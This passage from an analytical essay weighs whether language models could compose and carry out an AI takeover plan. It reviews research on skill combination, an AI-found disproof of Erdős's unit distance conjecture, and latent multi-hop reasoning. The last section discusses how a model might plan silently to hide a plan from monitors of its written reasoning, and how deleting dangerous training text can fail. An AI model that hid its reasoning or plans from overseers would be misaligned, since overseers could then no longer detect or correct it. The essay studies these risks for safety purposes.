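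Most of the recombination objection holds even if this reply is correct. Strategy, logistics and negotiation are old subjects with large literatures. If a takeover plan is a new arrangement of ideas from them, Byrnes's argument gives little reason to think a model could not compose it. One commenter made a similar point about automating AI research, arguing that existing fields such as statistics and performance engineering were developed enough for models to make a lot of progress without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

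A takeover might still need something like a new field if it depended on a technology that nobody has invented, or if coordinating thousands of copies of one mind required its own science. Byrnes's argument would then apply to the plan itself.

The argument probably matters more once the plan is under way. By the third week, a flood coordinator knows which depot manager exaggerates, which bridge is weaker than the map says and which promises depend on each other. None of this was in any book. A long struggle for control would produce far more such knowledge, and opponents would keep changing the facts. Notes might be enough if the facts were mostly separate, such as a list of suppliers who had broken promises. But if each fact made sense only in light of many others, a model with fixed parameters would have the same trouble that Byrnes predicts with linear algebra.

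A useful test would therefore give models long, harmless projects full of invented local detail, and vary how much the details depend on each other. If models with good notes did as well on the projects with highly interdependent details as on the simple ones, Byrnes's argument would give little reason to feel safe at any stage. If they did much worse as the details became more interdependent, that would be some reason to expect a competent opening plan followed by poor adaptation.

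### A plan without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would accept that AI can become very capable, but would still doubt that this gives it control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the view that it is something like a separate species.

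Their argument rests on the difference between intelligence and power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Carrying out a takeover plan would need money, access to systems and institutions, time, and some way to deal with people who resist, none of which comes from writing the plan.

Time may be the hardest obstacle to get around. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption, the slow process in which people change how they work. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. He says the gap between models and products is big, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A plan that depends on thousands of people and organisations changing what they do would face similar delays, however quickly a model wrote it.

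Narayanan and Kapoor present this partly as a prediction about the foreseeable future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their subject as the medium-term future of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, is mainly about the changes superintelligent AI might bring. Both could be right if the next several years go roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and a much more capable system comes later.

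People who see execution as the obstacle usually assume that planning is easy, but those who think about AI takeover disagree on whether it is. Some expect planning to be easy for an AI system. They argue that human groups need a simple strategy that everyone can remember and coordinate around, while a system with a much larger working memory could pursue many plans at once and switch between them, as chess programs supposedly do from move to move. On this view, there might never be a single grand plan, and the failure of one approach would be a small setback.

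Others think language-model agents are particularly weak at planning over weeks or months and at recovering when something goes wrong. If so, the first agents able to do serious harm might need a lot of effort to make a good plan, and might make fewer of them than a human group would. Planning would then be an obstacle as well as execution. This view seems more likely to be right about systems only just capable of a serious attempt, since a system can remember a huge number of facts and still be bad at judging which of its plans is failing. It may stop being true as training improves.

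### Using plans to get resources

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resources can grow. Company founders often start with little money and a plan that persuades someone to lend them more. A good enough planner might earn money, trust and access through ordinary work, and use each gain to get the next. Starting without an army or a bank account would then only make the plan longer.

Slow adoption may also be a sign that the technology is not yet good enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI was spreading slowly because the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for broad economic value, not just because all technologies spread slowly. He quotes Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away. An employer doesn't need to reorganise the firm around a capable new colleague, because the colleague works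 out how to be useful. An AI system with the same ability should spread much faster than electricity did.

The comparison with immigrants has limits. A person can sign a contract, open a bank account and go to court, while an AI system needs people to do these things for it or give it permission, and any of those people could refuse. The system would also have to gain resources without alarming the people who supplied them, and a rapid rise tends to attract attention. Good planning could reduce these difficulties, but the system would still have to deal with slow regulators and suspicious banks.

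But people might hand over much of the power themselves. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to envisage a future where human chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The executives would still be in control legally, but if they approved nearly everything an AI system recommended, that system would already have a say over money, staff and contracts. How much power this gave it would depend on whether the executives still understood the business well enough to say no.

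## Do models combine skills in ways no training text shows?

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) give a mathematical argument that as a model gets better at predicting ordinary text, it also gets better at combining skills, including most of the combinations missing from its training text. This is a reason to doubt that models can only combine skills in ways they have already read. A model with that limit could have every skill a takeover plan requires and still be unable to write one.

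### How better prediction could produce new combinations

The theory treats language as a long list of short texts. Understanding each text takes a certain number of skills, which the theory assumes are drawn at random from a very large set. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns and the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would also require understanding pronouns, along with a different mix of other skills.

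Arora and Goyal imagine adding multiple-choice questions to each text, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence at a skill is the proportion of texts needing that skill for which it answers the questions correctly. Its competence at a *k*-tuple, meaning a set of *k* skills, is the same proportion for texts that need all *k*.

Some of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several ways. The rest, called excess error, comes from the model's own misunderstandings. If any human reader can tell that the councilmen feared violence, but a model gives each answer a 50 per cent chance, all of its error on that question is excess. Arora and Goyal assume that excess error keeps falling at a rate researchers had already measured, roughly halving when both the model and its training data become ten times larger.

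A model with a low average error rate could still be hopeless at a skill such as irony or long division if its errors were concentrated in the texts that need it. The proof shows that this can't happen to many skills at once. Each text needs a random handful of skills, so a small set of failed texts cannot include most of the texts for a large number of skills. If each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10 per cent of texts, the formula guarantees that, for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31 per cent of the texts that need each one. If it fails on only 5 per cent of texts, the figure drops to about 16 per cent.

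Arora and Goyal extend the result from single skills to pairs by joining the texts two at a time. A model that fails on 5 per cent of single texts fails on at most 10 per cent of the joined ones, even if a mistake in either half counts as a failure. Each joined text needs 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. The calculation for a 10 per cent failure rate therefore applies again, with pairs in place of single skills, and gives the same guarantee of 31 per cent. So a model with half the excess error is at least as good at pairs, by this measure, as its predecessor was at single skills. Further tenfold increases in scale extend the result to sets of four and then eight skills, so *k* roughly doubles with each tenfold increase.

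Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills. If a model trained on ten billion words or parts of words is good at single skills, a model trained on ten trillion should be about as good at combining most sets of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so even that much text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

The theory relies on the scaling law, which has been observed in experiments but not proved. It also assumes that mistakes on the multiple-choice questions closely track excess error, and that the skills in each text are random and independent of each other, which real skills are not. The guarantee covers only texts of the kind the model was trained on, and only most combinations of skills. Any particular combination could be an exception, so the theorem is little evidence about whether a model can compose a particular plan.

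Two skills count as combined in the gluing argument even if they come from unrelated halves of a glued text. A model that understood a recipe and then a bus timetable would count as having combined a skill from each. The flood office requires a stronger kind of combination, because the number of open roads has to change the food order.

### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, designed Skill-Mix partly to test the theory. The test is harder than the theory requires, because the model has to write a text that combines the skills, not just understand such a text. Each of the 101 language skills had a Wikipedia entry or listing, and the 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling, were fairly rare. A prompt with *k* skills defined each one, gave an example of it, and asked for a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences. When the researchers tried the four-skill version themselves, they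 averaged more than seven minutes per question.

An answer could earn *k* + 3 points, one for each of the *k* skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. One example answer, about sewing, compares needles to the keys of an instrument and then changes the subject to birdsong. It earned the points for metaphor and red herring but not for modus ponens, because it said what would follow if needles were keys and never drew a conclusion.

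Each model had three attempts at each request, and only the best counted. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, graded each answer three times, and the majority decided each point. GPT-4 also scored by far the highest on the test, which is a reason for some caution. But five human graders disagreed with each other more than their average disagreed with GPT-4, so human grading would not obviously have been better.

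GPT-4 got full marks on 94 per cent of requests to combine two skills, 68 per cent with three, 52 with four, 36 with five and 29 with six. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 53 per cent with two skills to 20 with three and 8 with four. The largest of Meta's LLaMA-2 models got only 2 per cent with three. Within the LLaMA-2 family, larger models generally handled more skills, as the theory predicts.

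With five skills, GPT-4 got full marks only about a third of the time, but many of its failures were near misses, and it earned 86 per cent of the skill points on average. A missing metaphor does no harm in a paragraph about sewing, but a single mistake can make a plan fail, as when a relief plan gets everything right except the fuel for the lorries.

### How new were the combinations?

GPT-4's training data were secret, so nobody could search them for similar texts. Yu and colleagues instead estimated how many there were likely to be. They needed three numbers:

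- *p*ₛ, the average proportion of passages that show a given skill;
- *p*ₜ, the average proportion that are about a given topic;
- *L*, the number of sentences in the training text.

If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given set of *k* skills and a given topic is *p*ₛᵏ × *p*ₜ × *L*. When this number is well below one, most requests have no matching passage. If it is 0.07, for example, at most 7 per cent of possible requests have one, so a model that succeeds on more than 7 per cent must succeed on some requests that no training passage matches. If its success rate exceeds 1.5 times the expected number, or 10.5 per cent in this example, more than a third of its successes must be on such requests.

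The researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of training text, as a substitute for GPT-4's training data. They had GPT-4 judge whether random three-sentence passages from it showed a given skill or topic. They removed 17 skills that each appeared in at least 5 per cent of passages. For the rest, they estimated that *p*ₛ was at most 0.0144, *p*ₜ at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 50 billion. They also marked GPT-4 more harshly, giving no point for a skill if the answer named it. The table compares the results with the expected number of matching passages, and shows what that number would be if the average skill appeared in 5 per cent of passages.

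| Skills requested | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, full marks after filtering | Expected matching passages, rare skills | Expected matching passages, common skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 | 275,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 4.7 | 690 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 | 34 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 | 1.7 |

With five skills, GPT-4 needed a success rate above about 10 per cent and got 12. That margin is small, because the 12 per cent comes from at most 100 requests, and one or two fewer successes would have put it below the threshold. GPT-4's training data may also have been larger than RedPajama, and if it was ten times larger, the five-skill result would not show that GPT-4 combined skills in new ways. The six-skill result is much stronger, because GPT-4 needed about 0.15 per cent and got 8, so it would still pass easily with ten times the data. This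 is good evidence that by 2023 the best model could combine rare language skills in ways that probably didn't appear in its training data.

The calculation is much less useful for common skills. If *p*ₛ is 0.05, the expected number of passages for each combination of five skills and a topic is about 34, so a model could have read an example of each. The expected number falls below one only at seven skills or more. Strategy, logistics and negotiation are probably common in this sense, since newspapers, histories and business books are full of them. War and politics are also much more common topics than sewing.

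Strategy, logistics and negotiation also tend to occur together, which breaks the assumption of independence. A history of a siege, for example, is likely to cover the besiegers' plans, the food supply and the talks over surrender. If each subject appeared in 1 per cent of passages, independently of the others, one passage in a million would contain all three. If each subject made the next one ten times more likely, one passage in 10,000 would. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of their own skills. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* describes skills as forming clusters that often appear together, with a few combinations very common and most very rare.

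The Skill-Mix calculation cannot show that a plan using strategy, logistics and negotiation would be a new combination. In the broad sense, the combination is not new, because training text includes thousands of accounts of sieges, mergers and election campaigns, though the goal would be new. Skill-Mix shows that models are not limited to copying, but it does not show that they can identify which parts of a siege would carry over to a conflict between people and software.

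### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues tested whether small models can learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned two such models, which means training finished models further on a small set of examples. They divided the Skill-Mix skills into 53 literary and rhetorical ones and 48 others, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-4 then wrote 13,957 short texts that earned full marks, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, so the other 48 appeared only on their own.

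Before this training, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got full marks on 4 per cent of requests that combined three of the 48 skills. Afterwards, it got full marks on 37 per cent. Its rate also rose from 1 to 9 per cent with four skills and from 0 to 2 per cent with five, although it had never trained on a text with more than three. When the test drew on all 101 skills, the trained model got full marks on 15 per cent of requests with four skills and 6 per cent with five. The other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved from 8 to 49 per cent with three of the 48 skills.

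The models might have learned only what the test required. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained a version of the LLaMA model only on texts with single skills. It learned the format and became much better at single skills, but got full marks on only 5 per cent of requests to combine three. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at combining skills, and the benefit carried over to skills that the models had never seen combined. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* reports a related experiment in which a small model's score on a test of complex instructions rose from about −23 to 24 once its training examples included pairs of skills. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 59 on the same test.

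The gains with four and five skills are real but small. A model that gets full marks on 6 per cent of five-skill requests, with three attempts at each, can't be relied on to combine five skills. The skills tested are also qualities that a text can have side by side, whereas the steps of a plan depend on each other. RL experiments on tasks whose steps feed into each other test this kind of combination more directly.

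### Newer models and longer chains

In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests models on chains of skills. It draws on 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding, logic, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps. Every step after the first depends on the previous answer and uses a skill from a different area than the step before. A model might have to solve a math problem, use the result to arrange a schedule, and then use the schedule to find something in a table.

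All eight commercial models tested did worse when a skill was part of a chain than when they used it alone, with average losses of between 4 and 10 percentage points. The strongest models lost least: GPT-5.5 fell from 72.8 to 68.2 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 from 75.0 to 70.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.7 to 76.3. Planning scores generally fell most. On planning steps, GPT-5.5 dropped from 58.2 to 44.5 per cent, Opus from 67.3 to 56.0 and Gemini from 88.4 to 76.5. At later steps, models tended to keep using the previous step's skill and answer format after the task had changed.

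These models could combine skills, since they kept most of their accuracy on chains assembled at random. The losses still matter for a long plan, because the scores are averages over single steps. A model that gets 70 per cent of steps right would complete only about 3 per cent of ten-step tasks without a mistake, if its mistakes were independent. A model that detects and corrects its errors would do better. But He and colleagues made their chains by rewriting existing questions so that each referred to the previous answer, while keeping the original correct answers. The steps may therefore depend on each other less than they would in a real plan.

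Like the Skill-Mix prompts, the chained tasks mostly don't test whether a model can choose the right skills, because the question at each step more or less determines which skill it needs. *SkillNet* (2026) reports some evidence that tasks are harder when models must also choose the skills. Its "skills" are written packages of instructions that an AI agent can load when needed. Leading models did clearly worse when they had to find suitable packages in a large library than when researchers gave them the right ones, and the drop was larger on hard tasks. The flood official who never thinks of the railway line has a similar problem, although searching one's own memory differs from searching a library of files.

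### A proof that joined distant fields

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry without being told which skills to use. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, *C*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part must do so for every arrangement. The model found arrangements for which the extra part stays above a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that this number can be 0.014.

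*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the ideas the model combined. The model started from Erdős's grid, where the point (*a*, *b*) can stand for the number *a* + *bi*, with *i* the square root of −1. These numbers factorise into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems called number fields, which come from a different branch of mathematics, algebraic number theory. The degree of a number field measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions.

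Two more known ideas made this work. Results going back to Golod and Shafarevich provide an infinite tower of suitable fields of increasing degree, without the points becoming too thinly spread. An argument similar to one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose then provides many numbers of size exactly 1. Two points that differ by one of these numbers are exactly 1 apart, so they form a pair at the right distance. For a field of degree 2*f*, there are at most *A* to the power *f* points and at least half of *B* to the power *f* such pairs, where *A* and *B* are constants that don't depend on *f*, and *B* is larger than *A*. The number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*, which is a fixed number greater than 1.

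Letting the degree grow without limit was new in this problem, although mathematicians had already used similar towers of fields to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Sawin explains that the idea was easy to miss because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points from it. This gives Erdős's result again whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase but found the idea daunting.

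Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, says that to find the proof, a human would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields, and know the relevant theory well. The model met all four conditions. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The model chose the ideas as well as combining them. Arul Shankar read its written reasoning and found that it tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, before it reached the right idea and worked it out methodically.

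The mathematicians disagree about how original this was. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the remaining work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits means about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits about a trillion.

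Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints, such as looking for a counterexample and trying number fields of increasing degree. He thinks Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem would need quite a few more, because it depended on several surprising ideas. That would suggest that AI is best at problems that need wide knowledge and patience but only a few surprising choices, though Gowers doesn't expect progress to stop there.

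The recombination objection requires only the more modest view of the proof, that the model joined known ideas without inventing deep new theory. Even on that view, the proof is much better evidence than Skill-Mix, because the goal was new in an important sense, the model chose the ideas itself, and generations of capable people had tried and failed.

However, it is one success among an unknown number of attempts. OpenAI was testing its models on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Wood points out that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. In mathematics, those failures do little harm, because someone can throw away a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one.

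Somebody also has to be able to recognise the good one. In this case, mathematicians checked the proof first, and a full computer check came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version for the proof checker Lean, which assumes only two earlier results without proving them. The published accounts do not credit a proof checker with helping the model find the argument, but the model may not have needed one. A written proof contains everything needed to judge whether it is correct, so a careful reasoner can find the mistakes by rechecking each step.

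Unlike a proof, a plan that depends on other people can't be checked just by rereading it. A model that rereads its offer to a water supplier won't learn whether the supplier would accept. Gowers's measure assumes that a person trying the possibilities will know when one of them works. If the model can't tell, trying more plans may just turn up the one that best fits its own mistaken beliefs. Training has a similar problem, because feedback on strategy is much weaker than feedback on proofs. A comparison between models and experienced relief coordinators could test this too, if the researchers did not name the skills required and made each model commit to a single plan before anyone knew the outcome. If the models did about as well as the coordinators, their success in mathematics would be a much better guide to what they could do elsewhere.

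## Can models connect facts learned from separate documents?

Researchers usually use a very small puzzle to test whether models can connect facts. One document says that Clara's mother is Ilse. Another, which never mentions Clara, says that Ilse was born in Graz. After training on both, the model must say where Clara's mother was born. This is a two-hop question because the model has to get from Clara to Ilse and then to Graz. Ilse, whom the question does not name, is called the bridge.

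A relief plan depends on many links of this kind. An engineer might report that the city's waterworks gets its chlorine by rail, and the railway might give notice that the line closes when the river rises above four metres. A planner who had read both documents could work out that a flood could leave the city without clean water, even though this is stated in neither. If models can't make such links, having all the parts of a plan in their training text matters much less.

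A correct answer doesn't prove that a model connected separate facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say "the United States" because the country and the actress often appear in the same documents, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. They therefore excluded questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training. Other researchers invent the facts, so that no model can have read the answer.

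### Early experiments

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. In one example, a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would respond to "What's the weather like today?" The correct response was in German, but the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

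The models failed when training repeated each description in the same words. When training included up to 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded if it named only the company. Larger models did better. So a model can see a sentence many times without learning to use the information in it. This could be a problem for a detail that appears in a single manual, but probably not for general principles of strategy, which thousands of books restate.

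Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact that no document states. Developers might try to make a model safer by deleting dangerous knowledge from its training text, but hints could remain in other documents. The researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on its distances from other cities, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Each distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and several circles cross at only one point. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

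The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on about 5,000 examples per city for five hidden cities. The copies predicted distances to far-off cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. They also did consistently better than a guessing baseline when asked to identify a hidden city, its country and what people ate there, though training had included no such questions. They were worse at predicting distances to nearby cities, probably because they had not been trained to give small numbers.

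In four other tasks, GPT-3.5 had to infer the bias of a coin from individual flips, a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs, a mixture of two functions, and hidden values of 0 or 1 from formulas that combined them. It beat the baselines on all four, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave it. When the researchers put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it did worse, and it essentially failed on the cities, coins and hidden values. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with evidence that models can describe behaviour that developers have trained into them.

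The ability was unreliable, however. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the 19 functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complicated structures.

The result makes deleting dangerous text a less reliable safeguard, but it does not show that a model could recover a takeover plan in the same way. City 50337 was a real place, and thousands of consistent measurements indicated its location. No such set of clues identifies a takeover plan, which would require choices that existing documents do not imply.

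### Knowing both facts without linking them

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For 450 sets, they trained models on the separate facts and on answered two-hop questions, which ask where a person's spouse was born, to teach them to link the facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts. All four models, including GPT-4o, could recall those facts, and they answered two-hop questions about them well if they wrote out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

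The models may fail because a network processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have got about half the answers right. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the spouse facts into lower layers than the birthplace facts. Separately, they trained the model to represent the spouse partway through its layers. Neither change enabled it to answer.

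But the models could link two new facts if both appeared in the same training document or prompt, and they could link a new fact to one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. A model planning a takeover would usually be in one of these easier situations, since its general knowledge would come from pretraining and most of its knowledge of current events would be in the prompt.

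Smaller models can fail to connect facts even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* reports a test of 64 models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion words and parts of words. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and identifies which of them shares a birth year with each of three others. The model must then give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design, did clearly better, at about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put about a page of unrelated text among the facts.

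All the models could retrieve a birth year almost perfectly when the prompt stated it directly, so they failed because of the extra step. They are modest by commercial standards, since Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of the same size on about 15 times as much text. The researchers expect that larger models may well learn the skill.

### What goes wrong inside the network

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the failure in a small eight-layer model. They trained it on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, but kept 5 per cent of the facts out of those examples, so the model learned them only in isolation. In terms of the Clara puzzle, the model could answer a new question if other two-hop examples had ended with Ilse's birthplace. It eventually managed this even when it had learned who Clara's mother was only in isolation. But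 when it had learned Ilse's birthplace only in isolation, it failed however long training continued.

By the fifth layer, the model had usually formed an internal representation of Ilse, the bridge between the two facts. To check this, the researchers replaced that representation with one of Ilse taken from a different question. Once the model had trained for long enough, it often still gave the right answer, so the lower layers were identifying Ilse.

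The problem was in the upper layers. When the model learns the separate fact that Ilse was born in Graz, its lower layers retrieve "Graz", and its upper layers only have to turn that into an output. Nothing in this training requires the upper layers to retrieve "Graz" from Ilse's name, so they can't look up her birthplace when the lower layers pass them her name.

To fix this, the researchers looped the network, running its internal state through the same layers a second time. The second pass lets the model use the early layers, where the facts are stored, again. When only the birthplace fact was missing from the two-hop examples, accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent. When both facts were missing, it rose to 84 per cent. On questions in ordinary English, the looped model scored 79 and 66 per cent in the same two cases.

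In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out that controlled studies of this kind often train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real language models learn to predict every word. They taught small models all the facts about two separate groups of invented entities, gave two-hop examples for only one group, and then asked two-hop questions about the other. A standard network, a simple looped network and a more elaborate looped design all got at most 1.2 per cent right, whether trained on every word or only on answers.

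Looping alone was therefore not enough. The amount of practice may explain why the two studies had different results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the models about seven two-hop examples for each fact in the practised group, while Zhang and Chen gave two. Zhang and Chen report that looped models in other studies also succeeded when two-hop examples were much more common.

They then built a looped design called Baton, which passes Ilse to the second loop in the same form as a name the model reads in a sentence. Two of its three versions answered almost every question about the unpractised group when trained only on answers. When trained on every word, one of those two never learned the skill. Runs of the other peaked at 78 per cent on average but fell to an average of 49 per cent by the end of training, with individual results between 14 and 86 per cent.

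During the decline, the model could still recall both facts and usually still found the bridge, but it could no longer use the bridge to reach the answer. In a modified form of training, the decline disappeared when the researchers stopped training the model to predict the other words in two-hop sentences. They don't know why predicting those words causes the decline. Their models were tiny and were trained on only two sentence patterns, so large models may not lose the skill in the same way.

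These studies suggest that knowing the facts is not enough for a model to connect them without writing out its reasoning, and that the ability also depends on practice and on the design of the network. Like Abreu and colleagues' result on joined facts, they favour Cotra's practice argument over the argument from reading alone. However, ordinary text contains a lot of practice, since biographies and news reports often connect facts.

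### Much larger models

The strongest commercial models do far better than these small ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The questions joined subjects that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored less than 5 per cent.

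GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 per cent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because its reasoning cannot be switched off and the workaround may have missed some of it.

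Opus 4 and Gemini did best when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network can do further computation as it processes them. The extra computation therefore helped even though the model could not write down intermediate results.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One question started from Belgrade, whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions described Belgrade instead of naming it, which added steps to the reasoning. The table shows how often each model was right.

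| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same again, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's score fell from 62 to 20 per cent when the question added one well-known fact about Einstein, so it was still unreliable at connecting a long chain of facts without writing out its reasoning. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study was informal and used only 24 handmade prompts, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. OpenAI's system reported no written reasoning in any of the answers.

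Looping might explain the improvement. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers. Some experts fear this is a step towards models whose reasoning people cannot read. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping written reasoning interpretable.

Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which fits what happened in the eight-layer model. According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a larger model would also do more hidden computation before each word. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which explanation is right, because the two may differ in many other ways.

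Subramani guesses that an AI takeover would require "a lot of hops", but has no specific number in mind. The limit on how many hops a model can make without writing them down matters most when it plans entirely without writing, which it needs to do only to hide the plan.

### Why writing helps

Once a model has written "Clara's mother is Ilse", it only has to recall where Ilse was born. Her name is now in the text the model reads, so it enters at the lowest layer, as it did when the model learned her birthplace. Writing down the intermediate fact therefore has much the same effect as looping, and a model can do this hundreds of times in one task.

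This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well when they could write out their reasoning and no better than chance when they could not. *Physics of Language Models* describes the same effect for comparing and classifying facts. Models that can retrieve stored facts may still have trouble with these operations if they don't write the facts down. Writing them down first makes the task easier because the model can then reason from the written text.

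A planner may not need to remember everything. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) contrasts questions that a model must answer from memory with tasks where it can first search a collection of documents, generally with no limit on how much it searches or reasons. Relief planning is normally the second kind of task. A model that failed every silent two-hop question might still write a decent relief plan if it could take notes and look things up.

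Silent reasoning matters more for oversight, because people can read only what a model writes. If a model has to write out its reasoning to connect facts, people can monitor it. The results from the largest models suggest that this protection is weaker for them, though answering a five-hop quiz question is still much simpler than silently composing a whole plan. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing the protection directly by giving AI agents realistic tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

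### Noticing what nobody asked about

The wording of a two-hop question such as "Where was Clara's mother born?" shows the model that it must identify the mother and then find her birthplace. An official who asks for a relief plan doesn't specify the connections, so the planner has to realize that a railway notice matters for drinking water. Written reasoning can't help with that link until the planner thinks of the railway.

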